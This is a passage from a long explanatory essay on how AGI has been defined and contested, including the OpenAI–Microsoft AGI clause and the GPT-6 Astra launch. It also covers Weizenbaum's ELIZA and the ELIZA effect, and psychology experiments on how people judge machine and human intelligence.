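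That definition would be hard to apply in a lawsuit. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This standard is easier to check, but it has little to do with intelligence, since Apple makes roughly that much in a year, mostly from phones.

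Under a new agreement the companies signed in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then, or until 2030 if that came first. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to object, so it made sense to let outsiders decide. Microsoft's announcement did not include the definition the panel would apply.

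The arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap. Willison took this to mean the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI had not officially declared AGI, so the experts never had a declaration to judge.

Hanna and Bender argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the finances of the people trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe. The $100 billion test is a clear example of the first. Their criticism fits Gubrud less well, since he had nothing to sell and was warning against such machines.

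### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that AGI already existed. They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They argued that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines the same way.

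Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers, according to Johnson, who described the article for the university. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy, including the Turing test, which GPT-4.5 had passed the year before. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues thought current models had reached the first two tiers, and that hardly any people reach the third.

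They accused industry leaders on the other side of raising the bar by demanding perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody requires of an individual person before calling them intelligent. They argued that models can be intelligent even though they make things up, since people have false memories too. Nor did they think intelligence requires a body, since people would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it talked to them by radio.

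The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers, and nobody would call it intelligent. He also denied that it is a bias to treat people and machines differently, since we know that other people have brains like ours and that computers do not. He compared this to a shopper who can recognise fruit at a glance but ought to look more closely after learning that somebody has been making imitation fruit.

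Maudlin is right that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. But, as he acknowledges, a lookup table that could hold a conversation would be larger than the visible universe, so a language model must be doing something other than looking up its answers. His comparison is a reason to examine how the model works, but it doesn't show what we would find.

A second reply accused Chen and colleagues of lowering the bar. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their response in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that people have since weakened it to mean high test scores or a large share of economically useful work. They recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, then did the same with new ones. Nobody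 took this as proof of flexible reasoning. In their own study, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human judges, but gave confident ratings where the evidence was thin and the people held back.

### Who moved the standard?

The definitions of 1997 to 2007 give some support to each accusation.

Gubrud's definition is awkward for both sides. It doesn't depend on how the machine works, so it doesn't support the objection that language models reach their answers differently from people. He also defined AGI by the work it could take over, so the economic definitions that Quattrociocchi and colleagues present as a later change are closer to the earliest known use of the term than their own definition is. Their paper traces the concept to Legg and Hutter and does not mention Gubrud.

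Gubrud asked for much more than Chen and colleagues do. A system that wins olympiad medals but can't run a factory would have failed his test. Nearly everyone would fail it too, since few people can manage a mine, fly a plane and plan a battle. The first definition already set the bar above the level of an individual person, so it is wrong to claim that critics have since raised it there.

Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't help Quattrociocchi and colleagues as much as they suppose. It depends entirely on what an agent achieves, so it is as behavioural as the tests they criticise. It also sets no threshold, so one can use it to argue that one system is more intelligent than another, but not that AGI has or hasn't arrived.

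Goertzel and Pennachin's definition of AGI requires autonomous self-control and the ability to learn new kinds of problems. Chen and colleagues admit that language models don't set their own goals, but argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, citing the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. That may well be true of intelligence, but autonomy was part of AGI in the book that made the term popular, and it is also in OpenAI's charter, so Chen and colleagues have dropped a condition from the definition of AGI.

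On the other hand, none of the early definitions required perfect reliability, a body, or human-like efficiency in learning. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet. That is a reasonable requirement, but it adds to the original standard. So people who say AGI exists have relaxed that standard in one respect, and many who deny it have tightened it in others.

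Some of what Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote about the machines themselves is now out of date. Based on a few Erdős problems, they dismissed AI's mathematical results as recombinations of existing techniques, a claim that was no longer tenable by October.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the end of a press briefing, but the headline of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes the words to the company. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not claim that the model is AGI and uses the term only in the names of tests.

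"For me personally, I do think we're there," Brockman said of AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He added that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger for OpenAI but more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide whether the model qualified. Six months earlier, an official declaration would have gone to a panel of experts and could have cost Microsoft a great deal of money, but Brockman's personal opinion in September had no financial consequences.

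The obvious standard for judging Brockman's opinion is his company's charter, which concerns economically valuable work. OpenAI has a test of such work, GDPval, which uses tasks from 44 occupations. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) points out that the launch materials left it out. They included AutomationBench, another test of professional work, on which Astra scored 41.4%. That was the best result of any model listed, but it falls well short of Gubrud's standard of "essentially any phase" of industrial operations.

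Reporters also changed the standard, apparently by accident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, wrote that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system that can perform *all* economically valuable work at least as well as people, but the word in the charter is "most". The Next Web gave the definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, with no mention of work. A reader who compared Astra with one of these versions this year and another next year might think somebody had deliberately changed the standard.

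The ARC Prize Foundation handled the matter better. Its test ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover, so it comes close to testing the competence in new situations that Quattrociocchi and colleagues ask for. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in a standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In the second set-up, at its highest effort setting, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The foundation still declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. It had already said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

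Goertzel was unconvinced for a different reason. He told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark, which his 2007 definition did not mention. A machine that can do whatever a capable researcher asks, but faster than the researcher could, sounds a lot like human-level AI, although Goertzel may have meant only the tasks he had tried.

Brockman now finds the concept of AGI blurry and no longer thinks it has an arrival date. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that OpenAI had expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

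Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, has argued that AGI was a more useful term when it was further away. In 2007, no machine could run a factory, learn any skill or do most office work, so it hardly mattered which of these someone meant by AGI. The term is much less useful now that a single model can master an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people and still fail more than half of a set of office tasks. The old definitions give different answers about such a model, so anyone who needs a yes or no has to say which ability they mean. Microsoft and OpenAI, which had a lot at stake in the answer, eventually replaced the term with a date and a cap on payments.

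## ELIZA and the opposite error of seeing too much intelligence

If Brockman was wrong to say that AGI had arrived, he credited a machine with more intelligence than it had, which is the opposite of the AI effect. The classic example of this mistake involves ELIZA, a much simpler program that held typed conversations with its users. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote it in the mid-1960s and named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to talk like a duchess. The tendency to credit a simple program with understanding it lacks is now called the ELIZA effect.

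### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA worked from a script, a list of keywords with rules attached to each. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by turning their own statements back to them. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose.

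Each keyword had decomposition rules, which were patterns for cutting a sentence into parts, and reassembly rules, which built a reply from those parts and some stock words. Weizenbaum's example starts with a user typing "You are very helpful."

1. The program scans the sentence and finds one keyword, "you". It swaps "you" for "I", which gives "I are very helpful".
2. It tries the first pattern listed under "you", which requires the words "I remind you of". The sentence doesn't fit.
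3. It tries the next pattern, which is any words, then "I are", then any words. This fits, and the last part is "very helpful".
4. The first reassembly rule for that pattern is "What makes you think I am", followed by the last part. The program prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

The next time a sentence fitted this pattern, the program would use the next rule on the list, "Does it please you to believe I am", so that it didn't repeat itself too soon. The program didn't use the meaning of "very helpful" and would have handled "very purple" in the same way.

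Keywords also had ranks. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords, but "everybody" ranks higher, so the program could reply with a question about who in particular the user was thinking of. The question sounds perceptive because Weizenbaum had noticed that people who say "everybody" often mean somebody specific.

The program's best trick was a simple memory. When "my" was the most important keyword in a sentence, the program stored a reworded copy, which it could print when it later found no keyword. In the conversation Weizenbaum published, the user mentions early on that "my boyfriend made me come here". Much later the user types the single word "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. The program had found no keyword and used a stored copy, though the reply looks like insight. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual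 Understanding by Computers*, pointed out that every earlier reply had responded only to the sentence just before it, so any other continuity was in the reader's mind.

### What users did, and what later writers added

The 1966 paper contains very little about people being fooled. It says that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but it does not say how many or what they had been told.

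Weizenbaum's secretary, ELIZA's most famous user, first appears in his 1967 article. She had watched him work on the program for a long time, knew that it was a machine, and asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. He took her request as a sign of how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding. But he also reports in the article that he instructed new users to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, and never step out of the role. Some of the apparent belief may therefore have come from users following his instructions.

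Weizenbaum told the story again in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, and by then it alarmed him. *Weizenbaum's secretary* (McCarty, 2023) quotes a passage in which he was "startled" at how deeply people became involved with the computer. He also wrote that short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He had not tested this. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), he had built the program to study how people interpret machines and outlined possible experiments, but never carried them out.

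Neither of these accounts explains why the secretary wanted him to leave, but later writers have supplied reasons. Smithsonian magazine and the science writer James Gleick, in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, say that she wanted to continue in private. Gleick adds that she knew perfectly well how ELIZA worked, but Weizenbaum said only that she had watched him and knew it was a computer program. In the chatbot designer Richard Wallace's version, she is outraged to learn that Weizenbaum can read the logs. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* quotes an MIT professor's recollection that people did not understand they were talking to a computer, which can't have been true of her.

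The secretary may well have wanted privacy, which would make the story weaker evidence that she was deluded. A person writing in a diary doesn't want her boss reading over her shoulder either, even though she doesn't think the diary understands her. In 2019, Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam complained that the story had always sounded arrogant to her because it treated a human need as stupidity.

We can't assume that the published conversation is typical of ordinary use either. Berry and Ciston (2024) describe a continuing effort to find out who typed the user's half of it. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) recounts how Shrager and an MIT archivist found the lost source code in 2021, along with many unknown conversations. Weizenbaum had edited a lot of these by hand, though he may not have edited the published one.

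McCorduck, the historian of AI, was an independent witness to a better case, when a visiting computer scientist named Yershov tried the Doctor program at Stanford. He typed that he was tired from travelling, and the program replied with a question about his family. The Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* describes him confiding his worries about his wife and children while the others looked on. He knew it was a machine and evidently did not want privacy.

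### "Its magic crumbles away"

Weizenbaum wrote his 1966 paper partly to end the admiration for ELIZA. He began with the saying that "to explain is to explain away". Once somebody explains a program in plain language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. He hoped that readers would reassess ELIZA in this way, and added that few programs ever needed it more.

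Weizenbaum had made the same point in 1962, in a magazine article about a program that played the board game gomoku, and credited it to Minsky's talks. Observers who work out how a program gets its results feel a little fooled, and Weizenbaum concluded that the program's author sets out to fool them. He proposed measuring success by the percentage of observers fooled, multiplied by the time they took to catch on.

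This treats ELIZA and the gomoku program alike, but learning how they work should change our judgment of them in different ways. People inferred that ELIZA understood them because its replies were apt. The rules show that the replies had another cause, so withdrawing the credit corrects a mistake. A gomoku program that wins still wins after people have read its code. An observer who learns its rules can reasonably stop calling it spontaneous, but would be wrong to stop calling it good at gomoku.

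Weizenbaum himself was inconsistent about whether his programs understood anything. At the end of the 1967 article he wrote that they "understood what they were being told". He argued that we feel understood when somebody asks relevant questions and then solves our problem. By this standard he had a modest case that a newer version of ELIZA understood, since it could work out the area of a ball after checking that a ball was a sphere. But DOCTOR solved no problems, and he had just said that it concealed its misunderstandings.

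### Where the term came from

Neither of Weizenbaum's papers uses the phrase "ELIZA effect". In 1984 the sociologist Sherry Turkle wrote that some users tried to expose ELIZA as a mere machine, but many more avoided questions that might confuse it, which kept the illusion going. She helped to popularise the term in her 1995 book *Life on the Screen*, where it meant treating responsive programs as more intelligent than they are. In a book published the same year, Hofstadter used it for people's readiness to read too much understanding into words that a computer strings together. His simplest example was a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive customer might take for gratitude.

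The Jargon File's entry, which is probably older than both books, instead applies the term to the associations people bring to a symbol, such as expecting "+" in a programming language to mean addition. As with "AI effect", it is unclear who first used the phrase.

### Why people make one mistake rather than the other

Both mistakes come from judging an ability by a performance. People who overrated ELIZA assumed that apt replies required understanding, as they would in a person. Someone who underrates a capable machine may reason that it can't really have the ability because it works by simple steps. Turing and Minsky would have expected knowledge of the mechanism to determine which mistake a person makes, and for people who read how ELIZA worked, it probably did. It is less clear whether such knowledge protects users from overrating a program. The secretary and Yershov both knew they were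 typing to a machine, but a person can know that without having read the program's rules.

Conversation seems to matter more. A chess program that makes a bad move may lose, and everybody can see it. When ELIZA printed something odd, the user could suppose that the doctor had a reason for saying it. Weizenbaum observed that a puzzling reply may even improve the speaker's opinion of the partner, until the excuses become too hard to believe. Users of the Logic Theorist and Macsyma could not excuse mistakes this way, because a proof or an integral is either right or wrong.

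The distinction between feeling and ability also matters. Complaints about the AI effect concern abilities that people can observe in a machine, such as playing chess or proving theorems. The stories about ELIZA are mostly about sympathy, which nobody can check in the same way.

The same person can both overestimate and underestimate a machine's intelligence. Kasparov saw a human sense of danger in Deep Blue and later compared the machine to an alarm clock. Someone might similarly feel guilty about interrupting a chatbot and still refuse to believe it can check a contract.

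### Taking people for machines

People can also fail to recognise intelligence in other people. In the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest, judges exchanged typed messages with programs and with hidden humans, called confederates, and tried to tell them apart. At the University of Surrey in 2003, the confederates were a man and a woman. Two judges gave the woman the lowest score, "definitely a machine", two gave it to the man, and one gave it to both. In 2005, Huma Shah and a colleague named mistaking a human for a machine the confederate effect.

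Explaining how a program worked could not have corrected these judges, because there was no program. They must have relied on some idea of how machines write, and real people happened to fit it. A judge can avoid ever mistaking a machine for a person by calling everyone a machine, so warnings about the ELIZA effect may make the confederate effect worse.

A much larger experiment produced the same confusion. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had nearly 300 people hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was the person. These judges chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a character. They chose ELIZA 23% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o, which was far more capable but had no character to play. That need not mean they thought ELIZA understood them. In an earlier experiment by the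 same researchers, some judges thought ELIZA was too bad to be a modern AI and took it for an uncooperative human.

### What people now believe about chatbots

Surveys of whether people think AI is conscious give very different figures, largely because they ask different questions.

| Study | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming, 2024 | 300 US adults | about two-thirds thought ChatGPT might be conscious to some degree |
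| Anthis and colleagues, 2025 | 3,500 US adults, in 2021 and 2023 | in 2023, one in five thought some existing AI was sentient |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2025 | 838 US adults and 582 AI researchers | median chance that AI with subjective experience existed by 2024: 5% for the public, 1% for researchers |

The most quoted figure, two-thirds, includes everyone who did not rule consciousness out completely. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance would count towards it and would also be a typical member of the public in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues. The results are therefore compatible, and they don't show that most Americans believe ChatGPT is conscious. They also predate the current models.

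Attitudes to AI seem to be changing. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for metaphors for AI, collecting more than 12,000 responses over 12 months, and found that the metaphors became 34% more human-like. But people can use such metaphors, or be polite to a chatbot, without believing that it is like a human. In a YouGov poll, 46% of Americans said that people should say "please" and "thank you" to chatbots, and most of those who are polite to them said they do it because it is nice. A study by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026) suggests that people may attribute more mind to a language model as they gain experience of it, which would be the opposite of what happens when a program is explained to them.

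Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 people to rate a language model's consciousness and other mental capacities, then let them revise their answers to a task after seeing its advice. People who rated the model more intelligent followed its advice more. Those who rated it more conscious did not follow its advice more, and those who credited it with more experience, such as emotions, followed it slightly less. Most participants apparently judged whether the model had feelings separately from whether it knew what it was talking about.

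The biologist Richard Dawkins confused intelligence with consciousness. In May 2026 he described giving Anthropic's chatbot Claude the text of a novel he was writing. Its response was so subtle that he told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" Gleick calls this the ELIZA effect. The label is fair for the claim about consciousness, since a model trained on human writing could discuss a novel sensitively whether or not it felt anything. But ELIZA could not have told a novel from any other text, and the comparison hides the good evidence Dawkins had that Claude could understand a book, in the ordinary sense of being able to discuss it intelligently.

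Knowing ELIZA well can even encourage people to see too little intelligence in newer programs. Shrager wrote in 2024 that language models are "essentially as lost as ELIZA" when a conversation changes direction or refers back to something earlier. This was already untrue, because that year's leading models could answer questions about a remark from many pages before. In *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, Suchman (2026) argues more carefully that people work out together what they mean as circumstances change, and that no digital input can capture this ability. She says she does not want to belittle what computers can do, but a reader who took her title literally would underrate today's chatbots about as badly as some of Weizenbaum's users overrated ELIZA.

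## Experiments on why people discount what machines can do

Hofstadter, Kasparov and Weizenbaum's secretary are only three people, and the two men had an unusual stake in the matter, so their stories can't show how common such reactions are or what causes them. Psychologists have tried to find out by having hundreds of ordinary people read or watch something about machines and then answer questions. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford University ran the best-known of these experiments. They called their result the "AI effect", although it is not quite the same as the effect AI researchers had complained about.

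### What people consider essential to being human

Santoro and Monin started discussing the subject when DeepMind's program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players at the board game Go. They noticed that people sounded defensive about the news and soon turned to what the machine still couldn't do, according to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (2023). One possible reason came from social identity theory, according to which people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to and define those groups by contrast with others. If machines had become a rival group, people might change their idea of what makes someone human in order to keep machines out.

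To test this, Santoro and Monin drew up a list of 20 human attributes and sorted them by whether AI had them too.

| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Shared with AI | logic, calculation, memory, language, communication, following rules, predicting what will happen, telling faces apart, hearing sounds, feeling heat and cold |
| Distinctive to humans | love, happiness, desires, beliefs, morality, spirituality, humour, personality, relationships, culture |

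The researchers sorted 20 attributes into those humans share with AI and those distinctive to humans. To check the sorting, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones. In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated distinctive attributes such as personality, morality and relationships as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

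The five studies had 5,111 participants in total. The later ones addressed other possible explanations, such as that an article describing any non-human thing in human terms has the same effect, or that participants guessed what the researchers wanted and went along with it. But Monin told Simmons that the increase appeared every time they mentioned advances in AI, even when they told people only that AI was improving.

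Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people who read about AI would lower their ratings of the shared attributes, but this did not happen. People who read the article about AI rated logic as just as essential to being human as did those who read the one about trees.

Santoro and Monin's participants put more weight on what they thought machines lacked. They did not lower their opinion of anything, unlike someone who stops admiring quick arithmetic once calculators can do it. This supports Tesler's explanation that people define humanity by whatever seems unique to it, but not his theorem, which says that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The researchers also didn't ask about intelligence, and a person can consider love essential to being human without taking it as a sign of intelligence.

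Santoro and Monin blur this distinction in their summary for the social psychology society SPSP, where they compare their finding to how calculators made mental algebra irrelevant to demonstrating "true intelligence". If participants had reacted to AI that way, the ratings for logic and computation would have fallen.

The ratings may have held steady because the participants did not think machines had overtaken them. The 200 people in the first survey rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, including doing computations and remembering things. If the readers of the AI article had a similar view, they had little reason to lower their ratings of logic. They also took part in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. If the experiment were repeated today, people might downgrade logic and language, or they might have become used to sharing them with machines. Santoro and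 Monin leave both possibilities open.

### Does thinking become less important?

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 920 Chinese participants for *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, and did find the kind of drop that Santoro and Monin had expected. The experiments concerned "agency", which psychologists of mind perception define as the capacity to think and act, in contrast to "experience", the capacity to feel.

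In the first experiment, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, 80 read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and 80 read nothing. All of them then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 among those who read about capable robots, 5.20 among those who read about limited ones and 5.01 among those who read nothing. The difference between the group that read about capable robots and the group that read nothing was 0.46 standard deviations, a moderate effect by the conventions of psychology.

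The result is hard to interpret because a single rating covers both humans and robots. A person who has just read that ChatGPT plans and communicates well may decide that planning is essential for robots too, and move their answer towards the robots' end. This lowers their rating even if they still think planning matters just as much to people. Santoro and Monin's question did not have this problem because it was only about being human.

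Xu and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because Santoro and Monin's list included computation and detecting sounds, which people have long expected of machines. Ratings for these may have been low whatever the participants read. This explanation is plausible for computation but less so for language, which was also on the list.

In the second experiment, 350 people also said how strongly they agreed that robots were blurring the line between humans and machines. Those who had read about capable robots agreed more strongly, and this accounted statistically for about a fifth of the difference in their ratings of agency. Their ratings of the capacity to feel hardly changed.

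In the third experiment, all 330 participants read about progress in robotics. Half then read that the robots' behaviour was enough to show human-like agency, while the other half read that it was not enough, because the mechanisms behind it were fundamentally different. The second group rated agency as slightly more essential to humans, by 0.21 points on the seven-point scale.

The effect is small, but it suggests that people have two ways to protect human uniqueness. They can decide that an ability never mattered much, or they can deny that the machine really has it, which lets them go on admiring it in people. McCorduck's critics, who said "but that's not thinking", may have been denying that the program thought rather than changing their beliefs about checkers.

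### Judging art after AI

*Moving the Goal Posts* examined discussions in art forums on Reddit and critical reviews on the art site Artnet for a similar shift in how people judge human work. After the release of ChatGPT, forum users and critics gave more importance to criteria that do not apply to AI than to criteria that do.

Dates alone are weak evidence of a cause. ChatGPT produced only text when it appeared in November 2022, and image generators had already been public for months. Other changes in the art world could also have affected what critics wrote about.

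The study therefore included a preregistered experiment. Some participants evaluated a sculpture made by AI and then one made by a person, while others saw only human work. When rating the human sculpture, those who had already seen the AI one gave more weight to criteria that apply less to AI. Because the researchers controlled the order of viewing, this is much better evidence that AI art caused the change.

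The experiment's ratings alone can't show whether the participants were being defensive. A viewer might have admired a smooth finish because it took a sculptor years to learn. If a machine can produce the same finish in minutes, the viewer learns less about the sculptor from it, so it makes sense to look for something else. A viewer who wanted to keep machines out of art would also look for something else.

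*Moving the Goal Posts* describes earlier work on the AI effect as showing that people change their criteria for both "intelligence" and humanness, but Santoro and Monin's experiments, at least, tested only humanness.

### When a humanlike machine makes people seem less human

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that a more humanlike machine made people think less highly of humanity. We would expect the opposite if people wanted above all to protect their uniqueness. Kim and McGill showed 195 people a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing to music or running an obstacle course. Those who saw it dance attributed more of a mind to it and were more willing to support harsh treatment of workers, such as replacing factory meals with shakes, housing staff in tiny capsule rooms and making them wear tracking wristbands. Their average support was 3.04 on a seven-point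 scale, against 2.64 among those who saw the obstacle course.

Kim and McGill explain this by assimilation. When people place a robot in roughly the same category as humans, their idea of that category shifts slightly towards the robot. Because they still think the robot has less of a mind than a person, people in general then seem less human to them.

This explanation predicts that the effect will reverse if the robot is too strange to belong in the category, and a second experiment with 451 people confirmed it. Some participants read only that the robot could find its way around and make decisions in rescue operations. For them, the dancing video again led people to see others as less human, with an average dehumanisation score of 3.32, against 2.99 for the obstacle course. Others also read that the robot could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. For them, the dancing video led people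 to see others as more human, with an average score of 2.83, against 3.16 for the obstacle course. Kim and McGill also measured how threatened the participants felt, and taking this into account did not change the result.

Santoro and Monin's finding could still be true, because they asked a different question. A person may come to think that warmth is more essential to being human and at the same time see less of it in a warehouse worker. But other things besides feeling threatened by machines affect how people think about humanity. In a further experiment, Kim and McGill traced the dehumanisation to machines with social and emotional abilities, rather than purely cognitive ones, so there is little reason to expect a chess program to cause it.

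Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, report another result that fits poorly with the idea that people defend their uniqueness. They asked people to rate their own capacities to act and to feel, and how uniquely human these capacities are, before and after showing them answers from language models. Afterwards, participants rated themselves more highly on both capacities but considered both less uniquely human. The higher self-ratings may be a kind of defence, but participants also conceded some of the uniqueness they were expected to defend.

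### Animals and the choice of a dividing line

People distinguished themselves from animals long before there were computers. Monin points out that they used to cite language, reason and logic, abilities that machines now threaten to match. Xu and colleagues likewise observe that agency is supposed to separate people from animals, and experience to separate them from robots.

Research on animals has repeatedly made people revise their ideas of what is uniquely human. Anthropologists had often defined man as the toolmaker, but in 1960 Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees at Gombe, in what is now Tanzania, strip the leaves from twigs and use them to fish for termites. Her mentor Louis Leakey replied that scientists must now redefine tools, redefine man or accept chimpanzees as human. USC Dornsife's *What It Means to Be Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* gives more recent examples, including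 dolphins that call each other by name and bonobos that may notice when a person is confused and help.

Not every change of this kind was an evasion. When researchers taught apes to use signs in the 1960s and 1970s, critics objected that language also requires grammar. This was an existing standard, since linguists had put grammar at the centre of their subject before these experiments began. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped that his chimpanzee Nim would form sentences, concluded in 1979 that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers.

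The comparison with animals helps to explain why Santoro and Monin's participants changed their ratings. What distinguishes a thing depends on what it is compared with. Gold differs from silver in colour and from brass in weight, so someone can name a different feature each time without changing their mind about gold. People who have just read about AI may be thinking about how they differ from AI, while people who have read about trees may not. This would be a mistake if they took "essential" to mean whatever sets humans apart today. The fact that dogs can feel does not make feeling any less important to human life, and the same is true of computers and logic.

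### Four explanations and what they predict

Wanting to be unique is only one possible cause of the AI effect. The sayings and cases above suggest at least three others, each leading to different expectations.

| Explanation | When the change should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People protect human uniqueness | when a machine does the task, whether or not anyone can explain how | people readily accept that machines share the ability |
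| Explanation removes the mystery | when people learn how the task is done, even if a person does it | people who know the method are just as impressed |
| Researchers move on to unsolved problems | when specialists consider the problem solved | people outside the field change their views at the same time |
| People learn that the task was a poor proxy | when a machine does the task without the wider abilities they expected | people discount a machine with those abilities just as much |

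Santoro and Monin's experiments bear mainly on the idea that people want to protect human uniqueness. That motive would explain why ratings of the distinctive attributes rose, but not why ratings of logic stayed the same. Someone who had only learned that logic is a poor proxy for intelligence in machines would have no reason to change either set of ratings, because both concerned what is essential in humans.

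Questionnaires for the general public are of little use for studying whether researchers leave a problem once programs can handle it. If AI laboratories stop working on integration because programs have become good at it, the evidence will be in their researchers' publications and careers.

The idea that explanation removes mystery is much older than AI. An essay in Aeon describes how the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor inside would see the parts at work but nothing that looked like thought, so Leibniz concluded that the mind could not be a machine. Minsky would have replied that a visitor to an enlarged brain would see nothing that looked like thought either.

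### Telling people how the machine works

An experiment could separate the explanations based on mystery, uniqueness and proxies. Researchers would show all participants the same performance, such as a series of chess games, and ask how intelligent the player was. Some participants would not be told how the player chose moves. Others would read that the player either looked up stored answers or worked out new plans that also succeed in unfamiliar games, and the two accounts would be equally clear. Half the participants would believe that the player was a person.

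If people rate a performance as intelligent because it is mysterious, either explanation should lower the ratings, for people as well as machines. If they are protecting their uniqueness, they should rate the machine lower than the person even without an explanation. If they are correcting a poor proxy, the explanation based on stored answers should lower the ratings, but the one based on flexible planning should not. Turing's paper machine already allowed one of these comparisons, between a man who knew the rules and one who did not. Weizenbaum remarked that a program's magic crumbles away once it is explained, which implies that explanations would lower a program's ratings in such an experiment.

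In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch either no video or one of three short videos about language models (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2025). The first video explained how a model generates text, the second presented models as tools and described their uses, and the third presented them as possible companions. Participants then rated the extent to which language models had each of 40 mental capacities, from doing computations and remembering things to having intentions and feeling tired.

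The companion video raised these ratings. The mechanics video did not change them, although people might have been expected to see less of a mind in the model after learning how it worked. It did affect other attitudes, including how much people trusted the models' answers. In a second study, with 604 people, those who had seen the mechanics video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves, so they had evidently learned something from it.

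This is evidence against a simple version of the mystery explanation, but a five-minute video on how models produce text leaves much unexplained. A viewer may learn that a model predicts words and still not know how that can produce a good summary of a contract. Weizenbaum's readers could trace how ELIZA's rules turned a sentence into a reply, but nobody can do that for a large language model after watching a video. The 40 capacities also included many feelings, which people judge separately from intelligence.

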